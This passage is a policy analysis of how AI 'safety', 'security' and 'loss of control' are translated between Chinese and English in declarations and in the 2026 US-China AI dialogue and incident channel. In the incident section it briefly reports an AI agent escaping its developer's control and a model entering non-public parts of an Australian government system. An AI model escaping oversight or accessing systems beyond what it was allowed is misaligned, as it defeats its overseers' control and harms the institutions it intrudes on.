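American politicians have proposed a definition at least as broad as Li's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill's definition covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", operates beyond its intended scope, or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Meeting one condition is enough, as in Li's definition, and only the last mentions harm to humanity, so a chatbot that gave wrong answers could easily qualify.

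Other English definitions are much narrower. The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities, requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat the loss as permanent. Some researchers think only an AI more intelligent than humans could cause a loss of control, while others think any sufficiently capable AI could. A statement that scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025 describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control", which would exclude a chatbot that obeys a terrorist because someone still controls it.

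Stix and colleagues also looked at other industries. For carmakers, loss of control can mean a swerve off the driver's intended path. In US defence documents, it can mean an adversary's takeover of a weapon, or the loss, theft or compromise of information. This last sense is close to TC260's "loss of control" over weapons knowledge. English speakers do talk about losing control of information, but AI specialists seldom use the phrase that way.

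Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. They compared 12 scenarios by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), using economic damage as a rough measure of both. A "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its damage stays below the level at which the US government treats an event as a national one. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

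On this scale the wrong answers would normally be a Deviation at most, so a Chinese and an American expert could both call them a loss of control without either suggesting an emergency. The scale is less useful during an event, because it may not be clear at first whether an agent that copies itself will turn out to be a nuisance or a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues also disagree with Li about malfunctions. They think a malfunction could cause a loss of control even without any misalignment, while under Li's definition the malfunction can itself be the loss of control.

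Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control, such as Stix and colleagues, don't first explain what control is. Li does start by explaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. To achieve goals, people need to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and have enough power to deal with obstacles.

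Chin and colleagues' definition focuses on what people want rather than on the machine. In their example, a farmer with a good harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. Similarly, a society could control its AI systems perfectly and still fail to feed itself. It could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted the food supply badly enough. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that such situations have existed for a long time. Their definition is therefore even broader than Li's, and it would be little help to an official deciding when to declare an emergency.

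They are more helpful on the question of whose control is lost, which both glossaries leave open. They argue that control always belongs to somebody in particular, so one group can have it while another has lost it. For example, when a chatbot in China answers a question on a banned subject, the user gets what they wanted, but the company that trained the model to refuse does not.

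## What happens to the words in multilateral declarations?

English-language declarations on AI often distinguish accidents from attacks, but the distinction tends to weaken in Chinese. The UN's 2024 resolution calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but its official Chinese title uses a word meaning "reliable" where the English has "secure". In China's own diplomatic documents, the Chinese wording stays the same while the official English changes.

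### The Bletchley Declaration in the Chinese press

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories warn of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second risk is misalignment. They later ask developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

The British government published the Bletchley Declaration in English. China signed it, but there seems to be no official Chinese version, and two Chinese news outlets wrote "Bletchley" with different characters.

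The state-run *Global Times* report *首届AI峰会落幕，《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止"智能叛变"？* ("First AI summit ends: can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?") (Cui and Chen, 2023) translates the two risks as 有意识滥用 (you yishi lanyong), "conscious misuse", and 无意识控制 (wu yishi kongzhi), "unconscious control", and leaves out alignment. The English uses "unintended" to describe the problems, but "unconscious" in the Chinese describes the control, so the phrase seems to be about somebody who controls an AI system without noticing.

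Cui and Chen then quoted Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, on what the two phrases meant. For conscious misuse, Yao gave the sensible examples of malicious code and deceptive emails. For unconscious control, Yao suggested hallucination, where flaws in the training data make a model produce falsehoods that people believe. Hallucination fits Li Qiang's broad definition of loss of control, which includes wrong answers, but the signatories were writing about the most capable models, whose abilities "are not fully understood", and about harm that could be catastrophic. Yao also recommended 价值对齐 (jiazhi duiqi), "value alignment", so Chinese already had a term for the idea that the translation left out.

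The Shanghai news site The Paper omitted the sentence. Its report, *首个全球性AI声明：中国等28国、欧盟签署《布莱切利宣言》* (2023) ("First global AI statement: 28 countries including China, and the EU, sign the Bletchley Declaration"), mentions misuse and the fear that AI could threaten human existence. It translates "safety risks" as 安全风险 (anquan fengxian), the phrase TC260 uses for risks ranging from bioweapons to unhelpful answers. The report includes Elon Musk's doubt that people could control something much cleverer than themselves, but not the related worry that 28 governments had put in the declaration.

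These are only two news reports, and Chinese officials may have understood the English when they signed. Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation, had called for AI to stay under human control. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, headlined its report on his speech *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

### "Secure" becomes "reliable" at the UN

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note, records that the United States led the drafting. The resolution's English title is *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024). The Chinese text is also official, but it was translated from English; the UN labelled the Chinese edition of the draft "Original: English".

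In the official Chinese text, the three adjectives are 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai), which means "anquan, reliable and trustworthy". The translators could hardly write anquan twice in a row, so they used it for "safe" and needed another word for "secure".

Kekao (可靠) is a poor substitute because it doesn't suggest an attacker. A navigation system that has given correct directions every day for a year is reliable, but it isn't secure if anyone can reprogram it by typing the password "1234".

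Translating "secure" as kekao ("reliable") also causes trouble later in the resolution. The preamble lists reliability among the qualities that "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems must have, and the Chinese text uses kekao there too, so the same word appears in both the term and its description. In the passage on safeguards, the translators return to anquan for the physical security of AI and the security of the systems. A Chinese reader therefore meets the English idea of security under two words and has no reason to connect them.

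Russian also has only one everyday word for both "safe" and "secure", but the UN's Russian translators kept the idea of defence. Their title uses *bezopasnykh, zashchishchennykh i nadezhnykh*, roughly "safe, protected and dependable". The lack of a separate everyday word for "secure" made translation harder in both Chinese and Russian, but it didn't force translators to write "reliable".

The UN's Chinese wording will sound familiar to Chinese officials because its first two adjectives are also the first two in the Party slogan 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong), "anquan, reliable, controllable". In Chinese, a phrase that American diplomats had promoted therefore looks like a variation on a phrase of Xi's. The UN version soon became a stock expression too. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), Tsinghua CISS's preview of an American-hosted meeting of AI safety institutes, uses the UN's three adjectives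 to describe the meeting's aims.

The resolution is clearer where it describes dangers. One passage of the preamble warns that badly or maliciously designed AI could increase the risk of 事故 (shigu), "accidents", and threats from 恶意行为者 (eyi xingweizhe), "malicious actors". A Chinese reader can immediately see the distinction here that is lost in the title.

### China's Initiative and Action Plan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) in both Chinese and English, so both versions are official. The Chinese text contains anquan six times, and the English text translates it as "security" or "secure" each time. This is consistent, but it turns 社会安全 (shehui anquan), the safety of society, into "social security", a phrase that also causes problems in TC260's English.

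The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese text, *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), and the ministry posted the English as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan repeats the four qualities the Initiative called for in AI, but this time the English version translates anquan as "safety".

| Text | Chinese | Official English |
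|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | **安全**性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | "more **secure**, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| Action Plan, 2025, opening | **安全**性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | "**safety**, reliability, controllability, and fairness" |
| Action Plan, same sentence | **安全**和可靠的 | "**safe**, and secure" |
| Action Plan, open-source platforms | **安全**、可靠 | "**secure**, reliable" |
| UN resolution, 2024 | **安全**、可靠和值得信赖的 | "**safe**, secure and trustworthy" |

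The Chinese nouns are identical, though someone who compared only the English versions might conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety in under two years. The English version of Xi's speech a year later doesn't fit such a trend either. It translates the principle 安全可控 (anquan kekong) as "secure and controllable", while the English version of the plan has "ensuring safety and controllability".

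The second and third rows come from one sentence, in which kekao is translated first as "reliability" and then as "secure". The later phrase echoes the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement named in the same sentence, so the ministry's translators were probably matching the UN's English. Kekao means "reliable", so an English reader who takes "secure" there as a promise to defend AI systems against hackers is misreading it.

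Sometimes the English has "safety" where the Chinese has no anquan. In Chinese, the plan's section on AI anquan calls for 威胁信息共享 (weixie xinxi gongxiang), "sharing of threat information", and emergency response mechanisms. In cybersecurity, threat information usually means details of attackers and their methods. In the English version, the emergency response is to "AI safety risks and threats", which sounds more like a plan for runaway AI.

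"Misuse" also corresponds to different Chinese terms in different documents. The Initiative uses it in a passage on terrorists and criminal gangs, where the Chinese is 恶用滥用 (eyong lanyong), "malicious use and abuse". The Action Plan has "misuse and abuse" for 误用、滥用 (wuyong, lanyong), but 误用 means mistaken use. The Initiative passage is still easy to understand because it specifies who is doing the misusing.

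The Initiative calls for AI that is always "under human control". The Action Plan drops that phrase and never uses shikong ("loss of control"), keeping only the milder demand for controllable technology. Premier Li Qiang called for human control in person at the same conference, so the omission probably wasn't a retreat.

China also sent both documents to the UN Secretary-General. The UN circulated the Initiative in English as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The UN's Spanish edition of the Action Plan, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), lists English as the original language. Diplomats who read the Spanish edition are therefore reading a translation of a translation, in which the ministry's "safety" and "security" can merge back into one word, *seguridad*.

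### Paris, and a declaration from 2026

The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 reused the UN's formula in their statement, which calls for AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". France, which co-chaired the summit with India, issued it in French as the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) was among those who posted it in English. As with Bletchley, there seems to be no official Chinese version. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) gave the formula in English, and a Chinese translator could reuse the UN's Chinese wording, which includes kekao.

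China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not (DW, 2025). Less than a year earlier, American diplomats had persuaded the General Assembly to accept "safe, secure and trustworthy". The US administration had since changed, and Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit. Governments evidently consider much besides these adjectives when deciding whether to sign such a text, so China's signature is weak evidence that it shares the English distinction between "safe" and "secure".

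A declaration of March 2026 shows a different kind of slippage. A group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state wrote it, so it is not an agreement between governments. The Elders, an organisation of former leaders, published a Chinese version, *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) ("Governments must act now to govern AI in the public interest"), which uses *anquan* in the terms for public safety, peace and security, and AI safety.

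The signatories want AI anquan to also cover the technology's social, political and economic effects. Their concerns include mass surveillance, political disinformation and the erosion of civil liberties. But Chinese regulators already count political content under AI anquan, so a Chinese censor could endorse the sentence about widening the term and mean nearly the opposite of what the signatories meant.

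### Do specific behaviours translate better?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists who sign joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The fifth took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") prints the joint statement's English original beside an official Chinese translation, meaning one the organisers approve of.

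Most of the London statement is about cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists, criminals or lone individuals. The English calls this "misuse" and the Chinese 滥用 (lanyong). The statement turns to "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems", in Chinese 日益自主的人工智能系统的失控 (riyi zizhu de rengong zhineng xitong de shikong), only near the end. Both versions specify what gets out of control but not who loses control of it. Because they specify AI systems, shikong here cannot be read as loss of control over weapons knowledge, which is what it means in the heading of TC260's Framework 2.0.

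Some of the same scientists had been more exact two years before. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Tsinghua published in Chinese translation, lists "malicious uses" in its abstract separately from "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". That phrase makes clear who loses control, over what, and for how long.

Anquan still has several meanings in the London statement. "Biosecurity" and the "biosafety" levels of laboratories are both translated as 生物安全 (shengwu anquan). This causes little confusion, because "biosecurity" appears in a sentence about regions with weak defences against biological attack, and the sentence about "biosafety" levels adds the English abbreviation BSL in brackets.

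The two versions differ in places where the vocabulary is easy. In a footnote, the English defines "non-state actors" as people and groups outside government "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". The Chinese defines them as actors without government authorisation, whatever their motives, and doesn't require the capacity to misuse AI. A gang of hackers that a government secretly hires might be a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. The closing appeal mentions "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Specific wording avoided the usual trouble with anquan and shikong here, but the translation still needed checking.

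Participants in an unofficial US–China dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, openly addressed the problem of 安全 (anquan). In the English version of their conclusions, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), they agreed that the two countries use "safety" differently and that 安全 "does not map cleanly" onto American ideas of AI security. They described American use of "security" as focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Lin and colleagues would call loss of control a safety problem unless an attacker caused it, so the participants had to explain an English term that English speakers also disagree about.

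They propose official talks on "AI safety and security", which avoids choosing between the words. They also propose a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on "loss of control" scenarios, but don't define the phrase. The Brookings and CISS teams published their differing definitions three months later, so delegates who followed them could arrive with different lists of scenarios. Sun and Liu (2024), in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, had recommended that the first official US–China talks begin by exchanging views on AI terminology.

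The participants also recommend that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. A translator can put this into Chinese without using anquan or shikong, and without deciding whether it concerns safety or security. Lawyers could still disagree, in either language, about whether stealing a model's files counts as an attack.

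## Did the US and Chinese summit statements say the same thing?

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments used almost the same words to announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. The main difference was that the US wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Neither government used anquan ("safety" or "security"), shikong ("loss of control") or their English equivalents in its AI clause. The two sides still disagree about the purpose of the talks, and neither has publicly explained which incidents should trigger an alert.

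### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI's risks, its global governance and "issues of mutual concern", according to Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The two sides' statements raised different concerns. The White House said the American side had stressed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and had raised misuse, "including by the PRC". China's Foreign Ministry called for AI that is 有益、安全、公平 (youyi, anquan, gongping), "beneficial, anquan and fair", and protested against American 限制打压 (xianzhi daya), "restriction and suppression".

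The two accounts would disagree whether that anquan were translated as "safe" or "secure". Washington complained about how China used AI, while Beijing complained that Washington was holding back Chinese AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Geneva meeting stalled and advises both governments to send senior officials and genuine technical experts next time.

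In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment on AI in the series of meetings because it specifies who must have control and over what, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) shortens it to "human control over nuclear weapons", which could also cover guidance systems and early warning. The original wording would still be satisfied if a president ordered a launch because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles.

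Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS treats the understanding as a consensus between the two countries. In May 2026 Sun proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on what AI may do before a human makes the decision, which is harder than translating "human control".

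### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao and colleagues give the Chinese wording as 同意开展人工智能政府间对话 (tongyi kaizhan rengong zhineng zhengfu jian duihua), "agreed to carry out an intergovernmental dialogue on AI". Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no particular danger.

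AI Safety in China quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. A Chinese official could have come to discuss development and an American to discuss terrorists, and each would have been following their own government's statement. The Chinese formula is easy to translate, so the difference came from policy rather than translation.

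"Proliferation" is also a sensitive word for China because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and restrictions meant to keep models away from terrorists could stop them from doing so. Cai Cuihong, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, wanted the two countries to cooperate on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but warned that "AI security" must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

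The summit's main slogan, "strategic stability", had the same kind of problem. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of it in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". When the Chinese government described the relationship in September, it listed 尊重、公平、对等 (zunzhong, gongping, duideng), "respect, fairness, reciprocity". The White House wrote its own text, so the absence of "respect" is not a translation error.

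Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

### The September texts side by side

Negotiators met in New York on 20 September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account is a list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh, which China National Radio (2026) carried as *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus").

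The US and China issued parallel texts rather than a joint statement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House's clause and the English version from China's State Council. The table sets them beside the Chinese original.

| Point | White House | Chinese original | State Council's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
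| Status | "established" | 同意建立 (agreed to establish) | agreed on "the establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | 今年11月 (November this year) | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 | for "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the two English versions are so similar that the two sides must have shared a draft, or one must have worked from the other's. The Chinese version may be a translation from English. Its word for "benefits", 惠益 (huiyi), is much more common in UN documents than in ordinary Chinese.

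The remaining differences are small. The White House wrote as though the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese government had agreed to create it. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The word "next" is a little odd in a clause that sets up a new dialogue, but it probably refers back to New York. In a CCTV headline of 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announces the two sides' 首次对话 (shouci duihua), "first dialogue", on AI, a description that leaves out Geneva.

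*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI-related incidents" instead of "AI incidents". The longer phrase is slightly broader because it could include a dispute over chip smuggling, while an "AI incident" sounds like something an AI system does. The Chinese original has no word for "related" in that sentence, although it has one in the sentence about risks.

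The negotiators left out anquan, so they did not have to choose between "safety" and "security" or agree on whether loss of control includes terrorists' use of AI. This makes the clause easy to translate, but readers can hardly tell which risks the two governments mean.

### "Super Intelligence" and 超级智能

The names differ because on 22 September, three days before the state visit ended, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would call AI "Super Intelligence" from then on. He said he hoped other countries would do the same. He thought the new name sounded better and was more accurate, according to *特朗普："人工智能"一词低估了这项技术，美国将改称"超级智能"* ("Trump: the term 'AI' undersells the technology, and the US will say 'Super Intelligence'") from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

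An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition of AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "SI" in the White House's clause therefore means all AI, including chatbots on airline websites.

Specialists already used "superintelligence", written as one word, for AI far more capable than people. English readers can just about tell Trump's term apart from it by the space and the capital letters, but Chinese has neither. Guancha and other Chinese media translate his term as 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng), literally "super intelligence", which is also the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A Chinese reader who read about a 超级智能 dialogue could reasonably think that Washington wanted to discuss only hypothetical future systems, and that a 超级智能 incident would be a catastrophe.

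The American name for the dialogue is more confusing than the Chinese one. Beijing uses 人工智能 (rengong zhineng), the ordinary word for AI, which better describes the dialogue's scope.

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. Trump said the same, judging from Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry was more careful. Asked on 26 September about the American wording, a spokesperson said that China "respects the US formulation" (尊重美方的提法, zunzhong Mei fang de tifa), according to CCTV News's *美方用"超级智能"代替"人工智能"，外交部回应* ("US replaces 'AI' with 'Super Intelligence': Foreign Ministry responds", 2026).

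The Chinese spokesperson said that China "respects" the US move to rename AI "Super Intelligence", but did not say that China agreed to use the name. The Chinese government did write 同意 (tongyi), "agree", twice in item seven, where it was recording agreement. The spokesperson also used the ordinary term 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in the next sentence. The English headline of ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) keeps the verb "respects". Xi may have been more obliging in private, but the published Chinese texts do not use Trump's name for AI.

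Some Western reports lost this distinction. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) stated as fact that both leaders had agreed to use the name. Anyone who relied on that article would expect to find 超级智能 in the Chinese text, and might take its absence to mean that Beijing had changed its mind. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both attributed the claim about the name to the White House.

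Another problem with the CBS headline is that it uses the word "safety", which appears in neither government's clause. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story about a "new AI safety channel", does the same. The story refers to "AI-related incidents", so the headline writers probably added "safety" to explain the channel's purpose. A Chinese translator would have to translate "safety" as anquan, which would bring back the whole range of meanings that the negotiators had left out.

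Chinese commentators also added the word. In *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), China Economic Net (2026) described the dialogue and the channel as a platform for controlling 安全风险 (anquan fengxian), "anquan risks".

### What each government wants from the talks

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China had changed its position. Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) printed the question in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* ("Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China–US AI dialogue mechanism"). The reporter said China had supported a broad multilateral approach that included ethical rules and human control of AI, while the United States preferred a limited approach, focused only on AI anquan and on warnings between particular parties. The reporter added that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea.

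Guo didn't say whether it was. He replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing, then, sees the bilateral talks as one part of a larger system that should be built around the UN.

Washington rejects that larger system. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme of control". The two positions conflict however they are translated. The two governments could still agree on the clause because it commits them only to exchange views, which is compatible with both positions.

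They also seem to differ on how much governments should be obliged to do. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked people involved in the talks what the November dialogue might cover. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), argues that a verbal promise is not enough. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen to a government that doesn't comply.

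In July, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended a much looser arrangement, a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiated commitments. They would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. Neither article is official policy. But if the governments hold similar views, a Chinese negotiator may see an unreported incident as a broken promise, while an American sees it as a missed opportunity to share information.

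### What counts as an incident?

The Chinese word for "incident" in the September clause is 事件 (shijian), which can refer to almost any notable event. Chinese officials call protests 群体性事件 (quntixing shijian), or "mass incidents". Guancha used a more specific word, 事故 (shigu, "accident"), when describing a European proposal made just before the General Assembly. The proposal was that governments should share reports of serious 安全事故 (anquan shigu), or "safety accidents". The reporter who questioned Guo used another specific term, 突发事件 (tufa shijian), which means "sudden incidents" or "emergencies".

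The Chinese government wrote plain 事件, and "incident" is an accurate translation. Both words can mean a fault, an attack or a political scandal, so the clause is equally vague in both languages.

#### Escaped agents

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control is the case both sides are most likely to include. Yuyuan Tantian says both governments need to know quickly about 模型失控、逃逸事件 (moxing shikong, taoyi shijian), "incidents in which models go out of control or escape". The word "escape" shows that shikong here refers to losing control of the AI system itself, not of weapons knowledge.

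Bessent described the channel in similar terms in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said it would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI models. His phrase would cover an American agent that got into a Chinese computer network.

It is less clear what should happen when the damage is small or occurs elsewhere. The OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, the day of the New York talks, and staff stopped it within hours. In June another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had the strongest claim to a warning, but a channel between the US and China does not include it. Whether China should also have been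 warned depends on what "serious" means.

#### Cyberattacks

An AI-assisted cyberattack could also count. Stan reports that before the summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. A large attack on a power grid would qualify. Cai's list of subjects for cooperation includes cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Bessent's phrase "its SI models" makes these cases harder. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to break into an American hospital. The developer may not know who is using the model, and the Chinese government may not know about the attack until it is in the news. If "its" means any model made in China, Beijing would have to warn of attacks it may not know about. If it means only models under a Chinese company's control, the channel would miss the misuse by non-state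 actors that Bessent had put first in May. A government would also be very unlikely to report an attack it had ordered itself.

Sputnik's Chinese report of Bessent's speech does not have this problem, because its wording is broader. In it, Bessent promises prompt warnings of 人工智能相关的严重事件 (rengong zhineng xiangguan de yanzhong shijian), "serious AI-related incidents", a phrase that does not specify whose models are involved. The translation also replaces "SI" with the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

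#### Disinformation

Political disinformation is the most doubtful case. China Economic Net lists false information first among AI risks, before privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious misuse. Yuyuan Tantian mentions deepfakes that could damage public trust. A Chinese official could therefore regard a wave of fake videos about the Party as an AI incident and cite TC260's chatbot standard in support.

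But neither article proposes using the incident channel for false information. Both discuss false information as a general risk, and under the September clause "risks and benefits" go to the dialogue and only "incidents" go to the channel. The two governments could therefore talk about deepfakes once a year without ever alerting each other to one. American descriptions of the channel emphasize models and national security, and don't suggest that Washington would accept a warning about political speech. If China asked it to, the two governments would have a real dispute over the vague word "incidents".

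#### A mistaken intelligence report

Wang Zhiyuan's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN report of 18 September about a chatbot error that was not an escape, a cyberattack or disinformation. During the Iran war, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was completely wrong.

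CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Wang notes that the New York talks began two days after the story appeared, and suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel. The dates are the only evidence for this, and neither government has connected the two. Xiao Qian of CISS had proposed a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents on 12 May, four months before the story came out.

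The case is still a good test of the clause. The chatbot did not escape or attack anyone, and a human was supervising its work, so nobody had lost control by the Brookings glossary's definition. Yet a warning might have prevented a clash at sea. It is also unclear which line the Americans should have used. In the same list of outcomes, the Chinese government said the two militaries would soon sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. An error by a military chatbot could fall under either arrangement, and an officer with minutes to act needs to know which one applies.

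### What is public about the trigger

The public record describes the threshold for alerts in three ways, none of them precise. Before the summit, the American side proposed alerts for national security threats. The September clause dropped that condition and refers only to "incidents". In November, Bessent partly restored the limit by using the word "serious".

The threshold for an alert would greatly affect how the channel works. Wang Zhiyuan cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 1,664 AI 失控事件 (shikong shijian), "loss-of-control incidents", recorded by August, including 306 in July. If each July incident had set off an alert, officials would have sent about ten a day that month. Stanford's AI Index, which Wang also cites, counted 362 AI anquan incidents in the whole of 2025. The totals depend on who is counting and what they include, so "loss of control" can have the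 higher count even though it sounds like the rarer event.

The two governments would also have to agree on who decides what counts as a 严重国家安全威胁 (yanzhong guojia anquan weixie), "serious national security threat", and whether one side can set the threshold by itself. Wang calls this the main unsettled question. China insists on 对等 (duideng), "reciprocity", so that the United States can't define the term alone. Cai had already written in May that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

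"Reciprocity" translates 对等 well enough, and the White House also uses the English word. American officials usually apply it to trade, where it means equal treatment on tariffs, while Wang and Cai mean an equal say in writing the definitions. Two officials could therefore agree on the translation but disagree about whether an American list of reportable incidents was reciprocal.

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Wang writes that Bessent leads on the American side, but that no Chinese official has publicly taken responsibility for the channel. Berkowitz mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", which are generous given that nobody has named the channel's operators.

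In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao gave the same warning in May. A Chinese official who learned that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network would want to know at once whether anyone had sent it, and could not tell from a message that said only "SI incident".

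### Was there a November dialogue?

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The two September texts gave a month but no place. But Wang wrote that it would be in Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum were due to meet on 18 and 19 November.

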